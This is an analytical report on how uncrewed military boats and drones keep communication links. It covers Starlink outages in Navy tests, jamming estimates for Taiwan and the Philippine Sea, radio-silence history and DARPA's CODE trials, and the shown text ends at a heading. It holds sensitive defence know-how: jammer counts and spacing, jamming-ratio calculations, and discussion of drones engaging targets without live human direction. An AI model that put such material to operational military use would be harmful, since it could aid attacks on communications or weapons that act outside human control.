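The US Navy also uses Starlink for uncrewed boats that it is developing partly for a war with China. In August 2025, a worldwide Starlink outage cut off about two dozen of these boats during a test off California, leaving them bobbing on the water and halting the operation for almost an hour. This account comes from Jeans (2026), *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*, a Reuters investigation based on internal Navy documents and a person familiar with the matter.

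The August outage was one of several disruptions. In April 2025 the Navy tested boats and flying drones together, and wrote in its safety report that Starlink had trouble providing a solid connection because controlling many vehicles at once took so much data. The Navy also reported problems with Silvus radios and a Viasat network system. In the weeks before the August outage, another series of tests had intermittent connection losses whose causes were not immediately clear.

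Video probably accounts for most of the load. Modest video feeds from 24 boats add up to about 48 million bits per second, while a new cue for all 24 takes under 2,000 bits. The Navy could reduce the load by having boats send a still photograph when something changes instead of streaming constantly, but this would not have helped in August, when the whole network was down.

Bryan Clark, an autonomous warfare specialist at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the benefits of a cheap service available everywhere outweigh the risk of an outage during a future operation. His argument is strong for accidental outages, since even ten hours of failures a year would leave the network working 99.9% of the time, and few alternatives come close to its coverage. It is weaker if an enemy can choose when the failure occurs, by jamming or destroying satellites, because an hour's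 outage matters far more while an invasion fleet is crossing the strait than on a random day. Crowding on the network also tends to come at the worst time, because a force sends the most video when it has the most boats in action.

Remote control succeeded in the Black Sea and failed off California, but in both places a person could direct a boat from far away for as long as the satellite service worked. Operators reached the *Tsesar Kunikov* hundreds of kilometres from the nearest Ukrainian-held port, so distance alone does not end human control. The California boats were much closer to home, but a fault in one company's network disabled every boat that relied on it at the same moment.

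Stopping, as the boats did, is a sensible setting for a trial in waters that other people use, so the test is weak evidence of what the same boats would do in a war. In combat the Navy might choose another setting, because a target sailing at 15 knots can move 28 km during an hour's stop.

### Satellite links over Iran

US forces used satellite-controlled attack drones in combat less than a year later. The drone, LUCAS, costs about $35,000 and is a copy of Iran's Shahed-136. TWZ's *Cost To Link LUCAS Kamikaze Drones To Starlink Highlights Pentagon’s Ever-Growing Dependence* dates its combat debut to 28 February 2026, in the opening strikes on Iran. Some versions carry small satellite terminals that let operators track and redirect them after launch. The New Arab's *US debuts suicide drone in Iran after fast-tracked Pentagon procurement* (2026) identifies the satellites as Starlink and Viasat.

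Dawn's *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike during Iran war* (2026), which carries the opening of a Reuters report, says that Starlink guided the drones and that SpaceX demanded about $25,000 per terminal instead of $5,000. The Pentagon's spokesman called the story wrong. Musk had written in March that SpaceX's terms forbid using commercial Starlink on weapons and that the US government runs a separate network, Starshield. If so, the drones could still have been controlled by satellite through Starshield.

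If the higher price is right, the link adds about 70% to the cost of each drone. TWZ suggests that this could encourage the Pentagon to fit terminals to only a few drones in a group, which would relay messages to the rest by radio. Twenty drones with a terminal each would cost $1.2 million, compared with $750,000 for twenty drones with two terminals between them. The cheaper group would lose contact with its operators if the enemy shot down or jammed the two drones with terminals.

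The Space Review reports that Iran's jamming during the war concentrated on space-based systems, including GPS and Starlink, and caused widespread disruption. The US commander in the region called LUCAS indispensable, but that doesn't mean its satellite links held. TWZ reports that LUCAS can also fly to fixed coordinates without a satellite link. Fixed coordinates are enough to hit a building, but not a moving ship.

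The Pentagon also plans to add Hivemind, Shield AI software that lets drones fly as a group, avoid obstacles and change their routes with little supervision. TWZ notes that the US military still requires a person to authorise or supervise potentially deadly actions. A group of drones needs at least one satellite link to keep a person informed at long range, so this kind of autonomy reduces the number of links needed but does not eliminate them.

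### A drone ship deploys with an aircraft carrier

In 2026 the US Navy also began to use larger uncrewed vessels outside experiments. The acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, said that the carrier *Theodore Roosevelt* and its escorts had deployed on 8 October with a medium-sized drone ship, the first to accompany a carrier group. *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the carrier was heading for the Middle East and that Navy spokespeople did not name the drone ship. The shipbuilder Leidos (2026) had already identified the ship in September as the *Seahawk*, which is nearly 41 m long.

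The chain of command is only partly public. On 14 April the *Seahawk* passed from the Navy's experimenters to the operational fleet, under the administrative control of the Pacific surface force, according to a Navy photo caption (Eshleman, 2026). Five days later the staff of a destroyer squadron aboard the *Roosevelt* trained with Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 13, according to another caption, *Theodore Roosevelt Carrier Strike Group Trains with Unmanned Surface Vessel* (Plummer, 2026). This suggests a specialist unit runs the vessel and officers on the carrier direct it, but the Navy has not explained who gives it orders at sea or over which channels.

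Leidos says the *Seahawk* can avoid collisions, keep out of restricted areas, follow a set route without GPS and switch to another communications path when one fails. In Breaking Defense's *A Navy carrier is about to deploy with a robot ship*, Clark expected the ship to work mainly as a distant sensor and perhaps in electronic warfare. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research institute RAND, doubted that the Navy was ready to have it fire weapons.

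Other uncrewed vessels have fired missiles. During the RIMPAC exercises near Hawaii in summer 2026, a sail-powered drone launched two in coordination with the *Roosevelt*'s group, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Navy launches missiles from its first drone sailboat*. The Navy fired them through its Adjunct Remote Engagement System, whose name implies that somebody elsewhere controls the firing.

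The fleet is growing faster than the Navy's plans for controlling it. Military Times' *US Navy to deploy unmanned systems with surface forces this year* (2026) reports that the Navy went from four small drone boats to hundreds during 2025. It had about four medium drone ships in April 2026 (Sampson, 2026, *US Army tests autonomous boats during Philippine exercise*), and in September it announced contracts for 30 more at around $40 million each (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M*). A Navy captain said in Naval News' *U.S. Navy drills in at-sea USV fueling ahead of CSG deployment* that the Navy expects to have up to 30 medium vessels and thousands of small ones in the Indo-Pacific by 2030. Thousands of boats would put a far heavier load on the satellites than the few that strained them in April 2025.

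In February 2026 the Navy launched a small boat called the Lightfish off East Africa in an event meant to test it in open ocean with limited connection, according to U.S. 6th Fleet's *Lightfish Unmanned Vessel First Joint Maritime Launch* (2026). Martin expected the Navy to study how reliably it could communicate with the *Seahawk* and whether to keep it close or send it over the horizon. With antennas at 15 m on the *Seahawk* and 50 m on the carrier, a direct radio link would reach about 45 km. Beyond that the vessel needs a relay or a satellite, and switching to another path helps only if one is still working. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* adds that the controlling ship may itself be lost. A backup satellite channel would then be of little use unless somebody on another ship, or ashore, had the authority and equipment to take over.

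## How much open ocean can be jammed: a simulated attack on Starlink over Taiwan

Many of the drones and boats that now travel beyond the horizon depend on Starlink. An enemy that can jam Starlink only around its own ships cuts a weapon off for the last few minutes of its attack, but one that can jam it across a whole sea does so for hours, which is a much stronger argument for letting the weapon choose its own target. In November 2025 a Chinese journal published the most detailed public estimate of what jamming on that scale would take.

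### The simulation

*Simulation research of distributed jamming against mega-constellation downlink communication transmissions* (2025) models a grid of flying jammers aimed at Starlink terminals on the ground. Hanqing Gu, Zhuo Yang, Peng Zhang and Xiaowen Wen, who wrote the paper, are from Zhejiang University and the Beijing Institute of Technology, a major centre of Chinese defence research. The fullest account in English is *Silencing Starlink over Taiwan would be a massive military challenge*, a South China Morning Post report republished by Pearls and Irritations.

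Older communications satellites each stay above a fixed point on the equator, so a jammer can point a dish at one and leave it there. Starlink has about 10,000 satellites that cross the sky quickly, and a terminal that loses one switches to another within seconds. The team therefore chose to drown out the downlink, the signal from the satellites, at every terminal in an area at once.

The simulation used real orbital data to track Starlink satellites over eastern China for 12 hours. It placed virtual jammers 20 km up, 5 to 9 km apart, and calculated whether a terminal at each point on the ground could still pick out a usable signal. The tests varied the jammers' power and compared two antennas, one with a wide beam that spreads the noise thinly and one with a narrow beam that concentrates it.

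In the best case, the jammers were 7 km apart and each transmitted 400 W (26 dBW) through a narrow beam. Each blocked Starlink over 38.5 km² on average. Taiwan covers about 36,000 km², so blocking Starlink over the whole island would take 935 jammers, the number in the press reports. With half the power and 5 km spacing, it would take about 2,000.

The lower figure is probably too low even under the study's own assumptions. An area of 38.5 km² is that of a circle 7 km across, and the jammers are also 7 km apart. If each jammer covers such a circle, the circles touch without overlapping and leave about a fifth of the island uncovered. Covering the whole island would take at least 1,130 jammers.

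The count also leaves out spares for jammers that fail, mountains that block the noise, and any improvements SpaceX makes to Starlink. The authors call their results preliminary because they had no measurements of how Starlink's terminals receive signals from different directions, or of how much noise they can tolerate. The terminals' noise tolerance could change the count a lot, because a software update that doubled it would have the same effect as halving the jammers' power.

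The count also does not account for return fire. The Maritime Executive's *Study* (2025) points out that the plan needs air superiority. Taiwan's Patriot missiles can reach aircraft at 20 km, and an aircraft that transmits 400 W of noise is easy to locate.

### From Taiwan to the Philippine Sea

The same figures give a rough idea of what it would take to jam open water, where mountains are not a problem. The table uses a rectangle of 170 km by 400 km for the Taiwan Strait and an area of 5.7 million km² for the Philippine Sea, which lies between Taiwan and Guam.

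| Area to jam | Size (km²) | 400 W jammers (38.5 km² each) | 200 W jammers (18 km² each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything within 20 km of a group of ships | 1,260 | 33 | 70 |
| A lane 30 km wide across the strait | 5,100 | 132 | 283 |
| Taiwan | 36,000 | 935 | 2,000 |
| The Taiwan Strait | 68,000 | 1,770 | 3,780 |
| The Philippine Sea | 5.7 million | 148,000 | 317,000 |

No country could keep 148,000 jamming aircraft in the air. China might conceivably jam the strait for a few hours if it controlled the airspace. Jamming the water around a group of ships would take only a few dozen aircraft.

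China wouldn't have to jam the whole Philippine Sea if it knew where the weapons were, but small boats and low-flying drones are hard to find. *Don't Shoot the Messenger* (2023), a study of how satellite internet users can avoid being located, makes the similar point that an attacker who wants to jam users from the ground needs either many jammers or a good idea of where the users are.

### The jamming ratio

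To measure how much a jammer gains from being close, engineers compare the two signals at the receiver:

J/S = (Pj·Gj·Rt²) / (Pt·Gt·Rj²)

J is the power of the jamming at the receiver and S is the power of the wanted signal there. Pj is the jammer's transmitting power, Gj is the gain of its antenna (how strongly it concentrates that power towards the receiver), and Rj is the distance from the jammer to the receiver. Pt, Gt and Rt are the same three quantities for the transmitter of the wanted signal. The formula assumes open space, shared frequencies and a receiving antenna equally sensitive towards the jammer and the transmitter.

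Engineers usually give the jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S) in decibels, ten times its base-10 logarithm. If a jammer is 10 km from a drone and a controller with the same power and antenna is 100 km away, the jammer's signal is 100 times stronger at the drone (100²/10²), so J/S is +20 dB. If they swap places, J/S is 1/100, or −20 dB, and the jammer would need 100 times its power to match the controller's signal.

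The J/S at which a receiver fails depends partly on the data rate. Slower messages survive more noise because the sender can put more energy into each bit. In principle, a cue sent at 2,400 bits per second can tolerate about 800 times as much jamming as a modest video feed sent with the same power, so the jammer would have to come about 28 times closer to block it.

The ratio also helps to explain the Chinese design. Distance alone gives a jammer 20 km above a terminal an advantage of (550/20)², or about 760 times (+29 dB), over a satellite 550 km up. The terminal can offset this by pointing its antenna at the satellite. If it receives 1,000 times better from the satellite's direction than from the jammer's, J/S falls to about −1 dB. But the antenna has to point upwards, so an overhead jammer is harder to block than one on the horizon, and the noise from several jammers adds up.

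An attacker can instead jam the uplink, the signal to the satellite. The jammer and the user are about equally far from the satellite, so a large dish easily overpowers a small terminal. The satellite can respond by making its antenna almost insensitive in the jammer's direction. *Distributed Uplink Anti-Jamming in LEO Mega-Constellations via Game-Theoretic Beamforming* (2026) modelled a satellite doing this against four dishes in a ring around a user. As the ring shrank, the satellite could no longer tell the user's direction from the jammers', so it blocked the user too. Uplink jamming therefore also works best when the jammer is near the user. Several satellites can resist better than one because each receives the jammers' signals from a different angle.

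### How densely Russia jams

Russia's jamming of ordinary drone radios gives a real example of how densely jammers are deployed. New Kontinent's *There may not be much the West either can or will do*, a reposted press article, cites a May 2023 estimate by Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI that Russia had one major electronic warfare system for every 10 km of front, or about 100 systems per 1,000 km. One of these systems, the Shipovnik-Aero, has a range of 10 km. The estimate is more than three years old and leaves out the many small jammers that protect single vehicles.

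A line of jammers works on land because attacking drones have to cross the front. At sea, weapons can come from any side, so a fleet needs a ring of jammers. A ring 20 km out from a group of ships is 126 km around and would take about 13 jamming vessels or aircraft at Russia's spacing.

Jamming Starlink takes much more equipment. Russia's main system for it, the Volna Kupol Garant, is a set of trailers with dishes that track a passing satellite and jam its uplink. According to The Insider's *Russia launches mass production of electronic warfare systems to counter Starlink* (2026), eight dishes disrupt terminals over about 20 km². The system costs about $1.5 million and cannot operate on the move. Covering an area the size of Taiwan would take 1,800 systems and cost $2.7 billion. The number of jammers in the Chinese simulation is close to this, though the method is different.

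Thomas Withington of RUSI told The Insider that an area of 20 km² has a radius of only about 2.5 km, and that a drone can fly around it. A jamming signal also reveals the jammer's position to anyone looking for a target. The Next Web's *Russia tries to jam Starlink to counter Ukraine’s long-range drones* reported in July 2026 that observers had spotted about ten of the systems and that one Ukrainian regiment had helped destroy two, one of them within hours of finding it. Russia has since built more. *The days are long gone when EW complex looked like six trailers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Russia is also hiding them and that, by Serhii Beskrestnov's estimate, each covers about 25 km².

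The Russian claims are much larger. In TASS's *Russia begins mass production of Volna Kupol Garant EW system*, an unnamed defence industry source says that dozens of systems working together could disrupt all of Starlink, and that China has similar equipment. Nothing seen at the front supports the first claim. The second is plausible, since Chinese engineers are openly studying the problem. Besides Gu and colleagues, a group at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an has published a method for placing jammers, in *LEO Satellite Downlink Distributed Jamming Optimization Method*.

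### Would jamming at sea be strongest near the ships?

Russia puts its Starlink jammers near the towns and military facilities they protect, according to *Russia deploys powerful jammers to disrupt Starlink in war against Ukraine’s drones* (2026), a Reuters report published by the South China Morning Post. One jammer stood near Gelendzhik, on the Black Sea coast, until Ukraine destroyed it.

The Strategist's *Lesson from Ukraine* (2025) applies the same idea to the Pacific, but proposes jamming satellite navigation to defend against Chinese missiles. It argues that the United States and Taiwan have only a few air bases, ports and headquarters to protect, many of them on islands, and that eight to a dozen emitters can protect a city for a few million dollars. The author discloses past contract work for a company that supports one of the jammers he describes. His point about geography is still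 sound, and it applies equally to a Chinese fleet, which also occupies a small area relative to the sea around it.

A fleet can carry its own jammers. A jammer on a 30 m mast reaches a low boat at about 28 km. If the boat takes its orders from a relay aircraft 100 km behind it, and the jammer and relay have equal power and simple antennas, the jamming signal at the boat is already 11 dB stronger than the relay's at 28 km, and 26 dB stronger at 5 km. If the boat's antenna receives the relay 20 dB better than the jammer, the two signals are equal at 10 km, so the boat can get much closer before the link fails.

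Islands offer more height, and a jammer on a hill 500 m above the sea could reach the same boat at about 98 km. In 2018 US officials said that China had installed jamming equipment on Fiery Cross and Mischief reefs in the South China Sea, but those reefs are flat and more than 1,000 km from Taiwan. A satellite terminal that points upwards is also hard to jam from near sea level, so a fleet would probably need aircraft overhead or large dishes on its ships to block Starlink.

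The evidence therefore suggests that jamming would be heaviest near the ships under attack, but terminal guidance alone is not always enough to deal with it. If jamming starts 20 km from the target, a missile flying at 900 km/h covers that distance in 80 seconds, during which a ship at 15 knots moves about 600 m. The missile's seeker can find the ship fairly easily if an operator or a sensor has already identified it.

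A drone boat at 75 km/h needs 16 minutes to cover 20 km, and the ship can move more than 7 km in that time. With a camera 1 m above the water, the curve of the Earth hides roughly the lowest 20 m of a ship 20 km away. The operator would see little more than the tops of masts before jamming cut the video, and could not lock on to a ship as a Ukrainian FPV pilot locks on to a tank. Somebody else would have to identify the ship and send the boat a cue, or the boat would have to do some of the target selection itself. If the jamming reached only 5 km, the operator could see the whole ship first, and the boat would be out of contact for four minutes.

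### Jamming recorded at sea

Most publicly reported jamming of ships involves satellite navigation, so it is weak evidence of how easily an enemy could cut a weapon's communications link. In June 2025, during the fighting between Israel and Iran, the maritime data company Windward counted nearly 1,000 ships a day with disrupted GPS in and around the Persian Gulf. On 17 June two tankers, the *Front Eagle* and the *Adalynn*, collided near the Strait of Hormuz. The *Front Eagle*'s reported position had appeared on land in Iran two days earlier, but the United Arab Emirates blamed the collision on a navigational misjudgement. A month before, the container ship *MSC Antonia* had run aground near Jeddah in the Red Sea, and Windward linked the grounding to GPS interference.

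The formula shows why GPS jamming happens over such large areas. GPS satellites are about 20,200 km up, so a jammer 50 km from a ship has a distance advantage of about 163,000 times, or 52 dB. An ordinary ship's GPS antenna also receives from almost every direction, so it picks up the jammer along with the satellites. Starlink is harder to jam because its satellites are much closer and its terminals can aim at them.

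Links have suffered as well. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) records an extensive increase in Iranian jamming and discusses Iran's use of false signals against Starlink, both before the war with the United States began on 28 February. These suggest what a determined state can do over its own territory, where it can place as many transmitters as it likes.

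### Losing the satellites altogether

China could also attack the satellites directly. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*, current as of July 2026, says that China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile in 2007 and has since developed that missile into a working weapon against satellites in low orbit. It also says that a Chinese launch in 2013 reached 30,000 km, close to the altitude of the older communications satellites. China also has ground-based lasers that can damage a satellite's sensors, and its forces regularly train with jammers that target communications and GPS. They may also be developing jammers to target the US military's most protected channels.

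CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* describes increasingly sophisticated close approaches by Chinese satellites in high orbit. General Stephen Whiting, who heads US Space Command, said in August that opponents could threaten American satellites in every kind of orbit (The Washington Times, 2026). His command benefits from such warnings, but Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026) reports that the Secure World Foundation, which works from public information, also ranks China's arsenal among the three largest, with Russia's and the United States'.

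The publicly known American weapons against satellites are mainly jammers. Bloomberg Government's *Space Force to Use Three Jammers to Blunt Chinese Satellites* (2025) describes two new ground-based systems, Meadowlands and the Remote Modular Terminal, which join an older large dish and are meant to interfere with Chinese and Russian reconnaissance satellites. China has more than 510 satellites that can gather intelligence. The jammers could help US ships hide from them, but would not keep a US weapon's communications link open.

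Missiles are a poor way to destroy a constellation of 10,000 satellites. Destroying 500 would eliminate only 5%, and because the satellites keep moving, others would soon pass over any gap. Chinese researchers concluded in a 2022 article, quoted by The Maritime Executive, that the network has no clear centre and that losing a few satellites doesn't affect it as a whole. Debris is another deterrent. Russia's 2021 test against a single satellite left 1,500 pieces large enough to track. By June 2026 China had launched 368 communications satellites of its own into low orbit for two planned constellations, so it has more to lose from debris each year. The Secure World Foundation finds that countries have so far used only non-destructive weapons against satellites in active conflicts.

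A nuclear explosion in orbit could disable a very large number of satellites. The Space Force says that Russia is developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon, but the weapon would threaten Chinese satellites as well as American ones.

The network is easier to disable through something all its satellites depend on, as the accidental outage that stranded the US Navy's boats off California showed. *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) describes a similar disruption in Ukraine, where SpaceX's restrictions on Starshield, the military version of the service, disrupted longer-range Ukrainian drones from 14 October 2026. Crews had to keep testing how fast they could fly without losing contact, and slower drones were easier to shoot down. One commander said his unit lost more than $1 million worth of drones on the first night.

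Recorded hits on Russian equipment that day were 71% below the previous month's average. One day is a small sample, and some hits may have gone unrecorded because the video travels over the same link. Even so, no Russian jammer is known to have had as large an effect. SpaceX lifted the restrictions on 24 October, but on 12 November Zelensky announced that they were back along the whole front and in occupied territory.

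US forces are less likely than Ukraine to lose Starshield this way, since their own government is the main customer. Taiwan or another ally that borrowed the service would not have that protection. Kuragina concludes that Ukraine's most realistic course is to combine several communications channels with more autonomous drones, because an independent satellite network would take years to build. Her conclusion is some of the best evidence that losing a link can lead an armed force to seek more autonomy. However, drones that only navigate alone and finish an attack on a chosen target would meet much of Ukraine's need.

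## Radio silence, relays and short messages: DARPA's CODE trials

A fleet in the Pacific may cut its own links before an enemy tries to, because anyone who receives a transmission can work out where it came from. Two receivers in different places, each with a directional antenna, measure the signal's bearing, and the two bearings cross at the transmitter. Encryption doesn't help, because the listeners don't need to understand the message. From 200 km away, a 1° bearing error shifts the line by about 3.5 km at the ship, which is close enough to start a search or even launch a missile.

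By the horizon formula, a patrol aircraft at 10,000 m can pick up a transmitter on a 30 m mast from about 435 km away. Radar reveals a ship even more easily than radio does. The ship has to detect a faint echo, while a listener receives the outgoing pulse directly, so the listener can usually detect the radar from well beyond the radar's own range.

An article from the U.S. Naval Institute compares emission control, the practice of limiting these signals, to a dimmer. A force can turn off everything that transmits, leave on only navigation radars of the kind that thousands of civilian ships carry, or let one ship use its radar and pass what it finds to the others. When a force stops transmitting entirely, crews lose their radar picture and some of their radio channels, and pilots lose the beacon that guides them back to the ship.

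### A silent carrier in the North Pacific

In September 1982 the US Navy sent two aircraft carriers towards the Soviet submarine base at Petropavlovsk, in an exercise called NORPAC 82. The *Enterprise* operated openly and the *Midway* tried to hide. The naval history site NavWeaps has a first-person account from the *Midway* side, apparently by someone who flew in the carrier's E-2 radar aircraft.

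The *Midway*'s escorts spread out because the usual ring around a carrier is easy to recognise on radar. At night the ships showed lights that made them look like merchant vessels or cruise liners. Aircraft took off, flew practice strikes and landed without using the radio. The strikes went in the opposite direction from the real Soviet targets, and the E-2 flew with its radar off. By this account the group operated undetected for four days within range of Soviet bases, until its fighters revealed its presence by intercepting a group of bombers. It then evaded the search for another four days, partly by having aircraft transmit from positions away from the carrier.

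Radio silence forced crews to limit aircraft maintenance, because testing equipment could produce a transmission. When a man fell overboard in bad weather, less than 200 nautical miles (370 km) from a Soviet airfield, the ships broke silence to save him and talked to their helicopters by ordinary voice radio. The Soviets didn't notice, because none of their aircraft was above the horizon and the airfield was too far away. A 30 m antenna there could have picked up the radio of a helicopter flying at 100 m only within about 64 km. A silent fleet can't always know whether anyone is in a position to receive its transmissions, which are dangerous only if someone is.

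Other sources complicate this proud account. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Enterprise VIII (CVAN-65)*, an official ship's history, records that Soviet Backfire bombers scouted both carrier groups on 30 September and 2 October. The Christian Science Monitor's *US says Soviet bombers ran mock attack on fleet* (1982) reported that eight Backfires had staged mock missile attacks on both carriers. These reports may not contradict the *Midway* story, because it ends with the carrier joining the *Enterprise* in the open, and the official history has the two groups sailing south together from 30 September. But the *Midway* also had help from the *Enterprise*, which was drawing several mock raids a day, and a carrier hiding alone might have had a harder time.

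Earlier trials measured the benefit. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Angevine, 2011) describes the 1957 HAYSTACK exercises in the Mediterranean, in which carriers scattered among merchant ships and limited their transmissions. The Navy had expected a carrier there to survive less than two hours of war. In the three main exercises, all but one of the carriers lasted at least eight hours, and half lasted more than fifteen. In the last of the three, the *Lake Champlain* had to run a navigation beacon for night flying. The opposing side picked up the beacon soon after the start and attacked successfully four times.

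Exercise results need some caution because navies argue about who "survived". *Article Critical of Carriers Stamped 'Secret' by Navy* (Mintz, 1982) reports that the chief analyst of Ocean Venture 81, an Atlantic exercise, wrote that submarines and surface ships had successfully attacked the carriers, and that the Navy classified his article. Better evidence that hiding worked comes from a Russian account by a writer named Tokarev, quoted in Solomon's *Deception and the Backfire Bomber*. Tokarev recalls at least two cases in which the ship at the centre of an American formation was an oiler or supply ship made to look like a carrier on radar, while the real carrier sailed alone. He wrote that somebody had to see the carrier to be sure of its position.

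### A silent ship can still receive

During NORPAC 82, the E-2 would fly far from the *Midway* without transmitting, turn on its radar in a misleading location, and send the full radar picture by data link to ships that were keeping radio silence. A ship under radio silence stops transmitting but can still receive, whereas jamming interferes with any receiver it can reach.

The effect of radio silence on an uncrewed weapon depends on who is keeping silent. If only the launching ship is silent, its crew can watch the pictures the drone sends but can't reply. Permission to attack then has to come from someone who can risk transmitting, perhaps a headquarters ashore that receives the same pictures by satellite. If only the drone is silent, it can still take orders, but the people sending them can't see what it sees. If both are silent, they can still listen to a third party, such as a radar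 aircraft.

The sender of a one-way message doesn't know whether it arrived, so the usual practice is to repeat it. If each attempt has an even chance of getting through, at least one of seven will succeed 99% of the time, provided that the same burst of noise doesn't spoil them all. Sending seven bare cues takes less than a quarter of a second on a 2,400-bit-per-second channel. Submarines have long worked this way, and the U.S. Naval Institute article recommends that surface ships do the same, with text-only messages and set times for sending.

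Very short messages are also the hardest to jam. Soviet ships that shadowed American carriers in peacetime had orders to radio the carrier's position if war broke out, before US forces could sink them. They planned to use Morse code, which Tokarev, as quoted by Solomon, considered the only method that could resist jamming on shortwave. A 25-digit message sent at 20 words a minute takes about 25 seconds, which is very slow for a modern network but fast enough to report a ship's position.

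Radio silence is therefore a weaker argument than jamming for letting weapons choose their own targets. A commander who needs to approve an attack can usually break silence for a fraction of a second, or have someone else send the approval. It is harder to get the commander the information needed to judge the attack.

### What CODE was meant to do

DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for ambitious research, worked on this problem in a programme called Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment, or CODE. "Denied" means that an enemy is interfering with communications or navigation. DARPA's *CODE* starts with how many people drones need. Most require a pilot and a sensor operator at all times, supported by numerous analysts, so ten of them need ten crews and ten good links.

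CODE aimed to let one person supervise a whole team of unmanned aircraft. DARPA's *CODE Takes Next Steps toward More Sophisticated, Resilient, and Collaborative Unmanned Air* (2016) says the programme sought to cut the data a team had to send and the mental load on its supervisor. The intended targets were highly mobile vehicles and ships at long range. DARPA gave the main contracts for the second phase to Lockheed Martin and Raytheon, and Raytheon's software flew in the final trial.

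CODE saves bandwidth by moving work onto the aircraft. The drones share what their sensors find, divide up the tasks and plan their routes among themselves, while the supervisor responds to the team's proposals instead of flying the aircraft. DARPA's announcements don't give message sizes, so the figures here are invented to show how much this can save. Suppose 20 drones can all see the same ten ships. Sending a modest video feed from each drone would take about 40 million bits per second in total. If each drone instead reports every ship once every ten seconds in a 200-bit message, the supervisor's link has to carry 4,000 bits per second. If the drones first work out that their reports describe the same ten ships, they can send one merged list at the same interval, which takes 200 bits per second.

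Sharing also lets drones do things that none of them could do alone. A drone with a passive sensor may detect only the direction of a ship's radar. Two drones can cross their bearings to get the ship's position, as an enemy would do to them, without either one switching on its own radar.

But every step that shortens the message also takes a judgement away from the supervisor. A supervisor who sees only the merged list of contacts can't tell that two drones have combined a warship and a tanker into one contact, a mistake that someone watching 20 video feeds might notice.

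### The Yuma trials

DARPA tested CODE at Yuma Proving Ground, an Army range in the Arizona desert. Most of the aircraft were simulated, which is a cheap way to find out whether one person can handle a large team of them.

| | Trials announced November 2018 | Final demonstration, February 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Real aircraft | up to 6 | 6 |
| Simulated aircraft | up to 24 | up to 14 |
| Length | three weeks of ground and flight tests | four runs |
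| Opposition | simulated air defences, no GPS, communications cut | simulated targets, threats and countermeasures, with communications and GPS cut at times |

In the earlier trials, a human commander gave the team of drones its objectives. The testers then cut communications and GPS for long periods. According to DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018), the drones searched for, located and engaged both planned and unexpected targets without live human direction. These were practice engagements, with the aircraft standing in for armed drones.

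The team used six RQ-23 Tigersharks, small propeller-driven drones, for the final demonstration. DARPA (2019) reports that they carried out their objectives even without communications or GPS. An older drone that lost contact would go back to its last programmed mission, but a CODE team could adapt to new targets and threats and divide up the work again.

The unexpected targets matter most here. A person has already chosen a planned target, so a drone that loses its link and goes on to attack it is doing something like terminal guidance over a longer distance. But if a target appears after the link is lost, no person has seen it. The commander might have approved a type of target or an area beforehand, but DARPA writes only that the drones kept to the intent of the mission plan. Unless that plan specified the particular group of targets, an armed version would have been selecting targets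 itself. CODE therefore tried two responses to a bad link, using the same software for both. The drones sent less data so that a person could stay in charge, and carried on without the person when nothing got through.

The trials give little evidence of how well the second answer would work at sea. DARPA announced that they succeeded but didn't publish how many targets the drones found, how often they chose wrongly or how much data they sent. The Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft that DARPA had in mind. The testers scaled the simulated threats to match, but an aircraft that flies ten times as fast has a tenth of the time to swap messages before it reaches the target. The trials also used simulated targets in a desert, a much less cluttered setting than a shipping lane.

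DARPA planned to hand CODE to Naval Air Systems Command, which buys and tests the US Navy's aircraft, when the agency's work on it ended in 2019. The government owns the software, and the Navy had already set up a laboratory so that other services could use and adapt it. In late 2020 General Atomics used CODE to fly an Avenger, a much faster jet-powered drone, for more than two hours alongside five simulated ones. This partly answers the worry about speed, but it was a demonstration with only one real aircraft.

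### Ways to keep a link

CODE reduced what a link had to carry. Other methods make the link itself harder to cut or to find.

| Method | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Relay drone | Reaches over the horizon, and shorter hops are harder to jam | Has to transmit, so an enemy can find it and shoot it down |
| Mesh network | Messages can go round a lost drone | The radios share capacity, and there are more of them to locate |
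| Directional radio | Listeners outside the beam receive very little | Each end has to know where to point |
| Laser | Carries video, and radio jammers don't affect it | Cloud and fog block it |
| Short burst | Gives listeners less time | Needs more power, or a shorter message |
| Signal spread over a wide band | Can be weaker than the background noise | A patient listener may still find it |

A narrow beam is probably the most useful of these for a fleet that wants to stay hidden. A radio beam 3° wide is only about 10 km across at a distance of 200 km. If the signal outside the beam is a thousand times weaker, a listener there has to be about 32 times closer than one inside it to hear the signal. Solomon (2013), in *Maritime Deception and Concealment*, argues that emission control therefore need not mean complete silence. Ships can use highly directional links, or pass messages through a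 satellite or aircraft that is hard to intercept. He adds that a force still loses much of its normal communications capacity, and that unit commanders need rehearsed plans and the freedom to act without detailed orders.

Laser beams are narrower still. A beam that spreads by a ten-thousandth of its range is 5 m across at 50 km, so an enemy would almost have to fly through it to detect it. Keeping such a beam pointed at a small drone from a rolling deck is hard, and the weather over the western Pacific is often bad.

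A picture that takes 40 seconds to send on a slow link takes 0.4 seconds on a link a hundred times as fast, but over the same distance the faster link needs about a hundred times the power. Anyone listening for the transmission has less time to react, but the signal is much stronger.

Another method is to spread a weak signal over a wide band. The intended receiver knows the pattern and can reassemble the signal, while to anyone else it looks like noise. A listener who watches the whole band for long enough can still detect a slight rise in the noise. In theory, the listener's sensitivity grows with the square root of the time the signal lasts, so a 40-second picture is detectable at about a 45th of the power of a 0.02-second reply. Short replies would therefore stay hidden for longer than pictures. Solomon warns that an enemy may eventually pick out such signals, and he would hold some of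 these systems back until they are really needed.

A mesh network rarely fails when it loses one drone, but its drones can be in perfect contact with each other and still have no contact with any person. The testers created roughly this situation in the CODE trials.

### Relays and meshes in use

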